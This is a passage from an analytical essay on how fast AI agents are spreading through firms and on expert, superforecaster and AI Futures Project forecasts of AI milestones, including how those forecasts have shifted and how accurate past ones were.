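People who expect faster change reply that these frictions come from using AI as a tool, and that an agent that could learn a job as a remote employee does would avoid most of them. Firms already know how to give a new employee a login, limit what they can approve and check their early work, and they don't have to write everything down first.

This is a good answer to the problems of old software and undocumented knowledge, provided agents can learn over months in a job, which nobody has yet shown. It is less convincing on liability and checking. A manager gradually stops checking a new employee's work after seeing how they handle a range of cases, and can usually assume that someone careful with large claims will be careful with small ones. When an agent's abilities are more uneven than a person's, good work on one kind of claim is weaker evidence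 that it will handle another kind well.

The second reply is that AI can spread without established firms changing, because new firms can build their work around agents from the start and take customers from the established ones. The better results on newer code at He and colleagues' company fit this idea. Epoch AI has also found signs of very high output in the public code of OpenAI's Codex, whose developers use AI. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produces changes that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI, although that estimate comes from AI models.

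However, new firms take time to win customers. Starting from 1% of a market, they need almost ten years to reach 50% if their share grows by half every year, and less than six if it doubles. Growth will be slower where customers rarely switch or a firm needs a licence, as in banking and insurance. AI can also affect established firms that change nothing themselves. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy at least one software product because it could build its own with coding agents.

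AI companies' revenue is the third part of the reply. Mint put AI revenue at about $50 billion a year around the end of 2025. If unofficial reports are right, Anthropic and OpenAI alone had a combined revenue of about $135 billion a year by September 2026. The two figures may not count quite the same things, but factory electrification never grew at anything like that rate. Electric motors went from 5% of factory power to half in 20 years, which means their share grew by only about 12% a year.

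Revenue can rise this fast without many new firms adopting AI. At He and colleagues' company, spending per developer on the main coding tool rose about 20-fold between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. A few industries that use AI heavily can produce enormous revenue while most shops and offices buy almost nothing. This revenue is strong evidence that some customers find AI useful, but they may be paying for an assistant whose work they still check.

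### Poor reliability or slow organisations

About 80% of American firms use no AI, and unreliable agents can't be the main reason, because a chatbot is cheap and poses little risk when an employee reads its draft before sending it. Among small-business owners who use AI, 73% pay nothing or less than $100 a month, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026). Some non-users have little computer work for AI to do, and others don't know where to start. The overall adoption rate is therefore weak evidence of how reliable AI is.

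How firms use AI is more informative. In the Chamber of Commerce Foundation's survey, 64% of small-business workers who used AI said they used it mainly for personal productivity, such as drafting and summarising, and only 6% used it to automate work with minimal human involvement. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a similar gap among graduates of a Goldman Sachs business programme, of whom 86% used AI, but only 18% of those users had fully integrated it into their main operations. These owners are probably more ambitious than most, and many had already overcome the obstacle of trying AI.

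Friction may explain part of that gap, but OpenAI's own researchers face very little of it. They have the access, the skills and good reason to delegate, yet their agents still fail at more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For long tasks, poor reliability alone is enough to keep most firms from leaving agents unsupervised. Friction probably matters more for short, routine tasks where a firm could easily check the work or where mistakes would do little harm.

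The company in the paper by He and colleagues gives some idea of how long friction lasts when managers want change and pay for it. Its developers took ten months to double their output, much less than the decades that the slow-adoption view predicts for the whole economy. But these were programmers adopting a programming tool, and people still reviewed two-thirds of the changes. Even under these favourable conditions, the gain was small in the older code, which is closer to what many large firms have.

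Firms may also stop checking agents' work before the agents have proved reliable. The same company accepted AI-written code without human review because its reviewers didn't have time for all the pull requests, and nobody had to prove first that this was safe. If other firms do the same, the amount of work that agents do without human review could grow quickly even if their reliability doesn't, and the firms may discover the damage from errors only later.

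## What forecasters predict and how past forecasts turned out

Many forecasters have predicted when AI will reach various milestones, with dates ranging from 2027 to 2116. Much of the spread is because they predicted different events, and none of the best-known forecasts is specifically about reliable office work.

### The main forecasts

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher, followed by a system that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks and so could automate all white-collar work.

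The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how accurate forecasters are, runs a regular survey of AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters*, people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives their answers from April and May. One question asked when a model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. Another asked about AGI, which the institute defined as a system on sale that:

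- outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation;
- does so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job;
- costs no more than five times as much to run as a person costs to employ.

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has a question on the "first general AI system". To count, a system must be able to assemble a model car and get through a two-hour conversation with people trying to expose it as a machine. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 about both tasks and whole occupations.

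| Forecaster | Event | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | 80% success on software tasks of eight hours or more | 2028 |
| Experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2030 |
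| Public, spring 2026 | The same | 2037 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | 2032 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI as defined above | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |

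### How much of the spread comes from definitions

The experts' dates for the eight-hour milestone and for AGI are 20 years apart, and the superforecasters' are 19 years apart. The two groups differ by only two or three years on either event. The 69-year gap between the last two rows is more surprising, because a machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation too. It suggests that many researchers were reacting to the wording.

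Even at a constant rate of progress, these milestones would be years apart. The table below extends the earlier calculation from METR's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026. The last row roughly represents AI being dependable in every office job, including those where its horizons are a hundred times shorter than on METR's software tasks.

| Event | Doublings needed | Date if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Date if it doubles every 12 months |
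|---|---|---|---|
| 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | 1.4 | October 2026 | September 2027 |
| 80% success on month-long software tasks | 5.8 | April 2028 | February 2032 |
| 99% success on month-long tasks in the hardest jobs | 18 | May 2032 | mid-2044 |

The experts expected much slower growth than this. METR's best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, which implies a doubling about every seven months. Reaching eight hours from there takes only 1.2 more doublings, but they forecast it for 2030, which implies roughly two and a half to three years per doubling. They may have expected a sharp slowdown, or they may have answered the two questions without comparing them. The milestone also covers tasks of eight hours "or more", which are somewhat harder than tasks of exactly eight hours.

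The AGI dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. If it does, the experts' forecast was a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives unconditional chances of 20%, 40% and 60%, so AGI becomes more likely than not in about 2057. These dates are for when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it does.

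Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project think AI could well beat top experts at virtually everything more than 20 years before the institute's experts expect AGI. Different definitions don't explain the gap, because beating top experts at virtually everything is at least as demanding as the institute's definition of AGI. Part of the gap may be due to timing, since the institute's experts answered six months before METR published its findings on Anthropic. Most of it is probably a real disagreement about whether AI research will speed itself up.

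### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

In January 2026 HotNews.ro, relaying The Guardian, reported that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast of fully autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s. The report made the change look larger than it was. According to Astral Codex Ten, when AI 2027 came out, 2027 was only the single most likely year. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028, and his co-authors' medians were later. The group's correction, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), describes gradual changes. To reduce the confusion, the group also changed the default assumptions in its online model from Lifland's to Kokotajlo's.

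| Date of forecast | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Rapid self-improvement of AI | 2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | about the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 (all authors) |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an automated coder as AI so useful for programming that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it. The group's forecast for it moved in April, partly because of new results and partly because the group lowered the time horizon it assumed such a system would need from three years to one. If time horizons double every four months, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months, without any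 new evidence about what models can do.

The November change was a response to METR's report, from which Lifland and colleagues calculated that progress at Anthropic was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% in their model, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions.

They tried several ways of estimating the date of a superhuman AI researcher. Keeping only the runs of their model that matched the new figure gave February 2027. Extending the recent improvement in AI's *research taste*, its ability to choose promising experiments, gave July or September 2027, and extending staff's estimates of their own productivity gave mid-2028. These results are not fully independent, because nearly all rest on METR's estimate or Anthropic's data. If the acceleration was closer to 1.4, as Ord argues, most of the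 dates would be later.

### Forecasts of test scores

Forecasters have often underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests, especially when predicting several years ahead. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts about AI and other risks. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025, and experts in the field gave 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

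A later survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, closed on 20 December 2025. The median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, but GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing. This is weak evidence of five years' progress in a few weeks, because the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A model that solves five of 15 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, three different problems in all.

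The experts' time horizon forecast also seems to have been too low. While the survey was still open, METR published a result only 18 minutes short of the experts' forecast for the end of 2026.

Mathematics may have produced the largest surprise. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Patel says a model solved one in 2026. An early success doesn't contradict that forecast, but spreading the 60% evenly over the 15 years gives each year only about a 4% chance.

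Forecasts for a single year have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was about right for tests of AI research tasks and difficult mathematics, fairly close for tests of computer use and fixing software bugs, and 20 percentage points too low for a cybersecurity test. Some forecasters who got the cybersecurity test wrong had reasoned that it was hard and had not extended the trend in its scores.

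A small error in the assumed growth rate compounds over time. If a forecaster expects horizons to double every seven months and they double every four, the forecast is too low by a factor of 2.4 after one year and about 14 after three.

In 2025, the statistician Nate Silver and the economist Tyler Cowen disagreed about when AI would match top human forecasters. Silver expected it to take 10 to 15 years and Cowen expected one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the institute thought AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its own test. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

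Cowen looks much closer to right so far, though the matter isn't quite settled. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 but by only 0.26 in summer 2026, a gap that could easily be chance. Four of the ten professionals, scored individually, still beat every bot.

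### Forecasts of use at work

Predictions about AI at work have a worse reputation, and a small tracking site illustrates why. In AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), five forecasts had been settled by September. The one that came true was about a test result, the Olympiad gold medal. The four that failed were that:

- AI would make radiologists obsolete;
- AI would write 90% of code;
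- AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025;
- agents would join the workforce in 2025.

However, the site picks the "loudest" public predictions, mostly from people who run AI companies or are famous for their views on AI. The institute's panelists answer privately and give probabilities. Any difference in accuracy between the two groups could therefore come from what they forecast or from who was forecasting. Comparing the same forecasters' results on both kinds of question is more informative.

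AI 2027 made both kinds of forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, averaged over very different measures. At that pace, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the group's own estimate, AI's boost to programmers' productivity was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, while AI companies' revenue was at 80%. According to a reply on the same blog, revenue has since passed the scenario's prediction.

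Cotra also greatly underestimated revenue in her December 2024 predictions for the end of 2025, but she somewhat overestimated test scores. She later scored the predictions in Planned Obsolescence.

People have underestimated how much customers would pay for AI at work and overestimated how soon it would make workers more productive or replace them. These errors are compatible if most customers are buying AI to assist staff they still employ. Naam's finding that AI 2027 greatly overstated the length of real tasks is another example of overestimation.

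The assessment of productivity could also change quickly. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to the speed of AI research was five months *ahead* of the scenario. Either AI's usefulness grew very quickly during 2026, or at least one of the two measurements is very inaccurate. Both depend partly on researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them, which have been unreliable in the past.

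### What to make of dates that keep moving

During 2025 many forecasters moved their dates later. Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the International AI Safety Report, told The Guardian that people had noticed how uneven AI's performance was and how much inertia the real world has. Wiblin recorded a video explaining this change, but opinion had begun to shift back by the time he published it. The METR report then surprised even people who follow AI research closely. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that improves AI).

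It is reasonable to change a forecast after new evidence, but if people could tell in advance which way the forecast would move, the forecaster should have changed it sooner. Mowshowitz makes roughly this complaint about the latest changes, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration for months. But the changes of the past two years went in both directions, so they give little reason to expect the next one to bring the dates forward again.

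The size of the changes is more useful, because it shows how uncertain the forecasts must be. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved by about three years, mainly because of one report, so another report could plausibly move it by as much. One forecaster, commenting on a LessWrong copy of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, corrected his own summary of his views and added that they "aren't that stable on reflection". Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in their experts' forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between people, so picking the right expert would remove only part of the uncertainty.

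The AI Futures Project said it expected another year of results to make its forecast more certain, but that uncertainty could grow if progress turned out slower. Computing power and research staff would then be growing more slowly in the years that matter, which would spread the possible dates over a longer period.

Doing most computer-based work reliably is harder than succeeding at 80% of eight-hour software tasks, but easier than outperforming nearly every professional in every office occupation. The institute's experts would therefore presumably expect AI to do it between 2030 and 2050, and its superforecasters between 2028 and 2047. The early ends of those ranges are probably too late, because they concern a test and both groups have tended to underestimate how well AI will do on tests. The late ends depend on how AI does in thousands of ordinary jobs, and too few forecasts of that kind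 have been resolved to show whether these groups tend to predict too early or too late.
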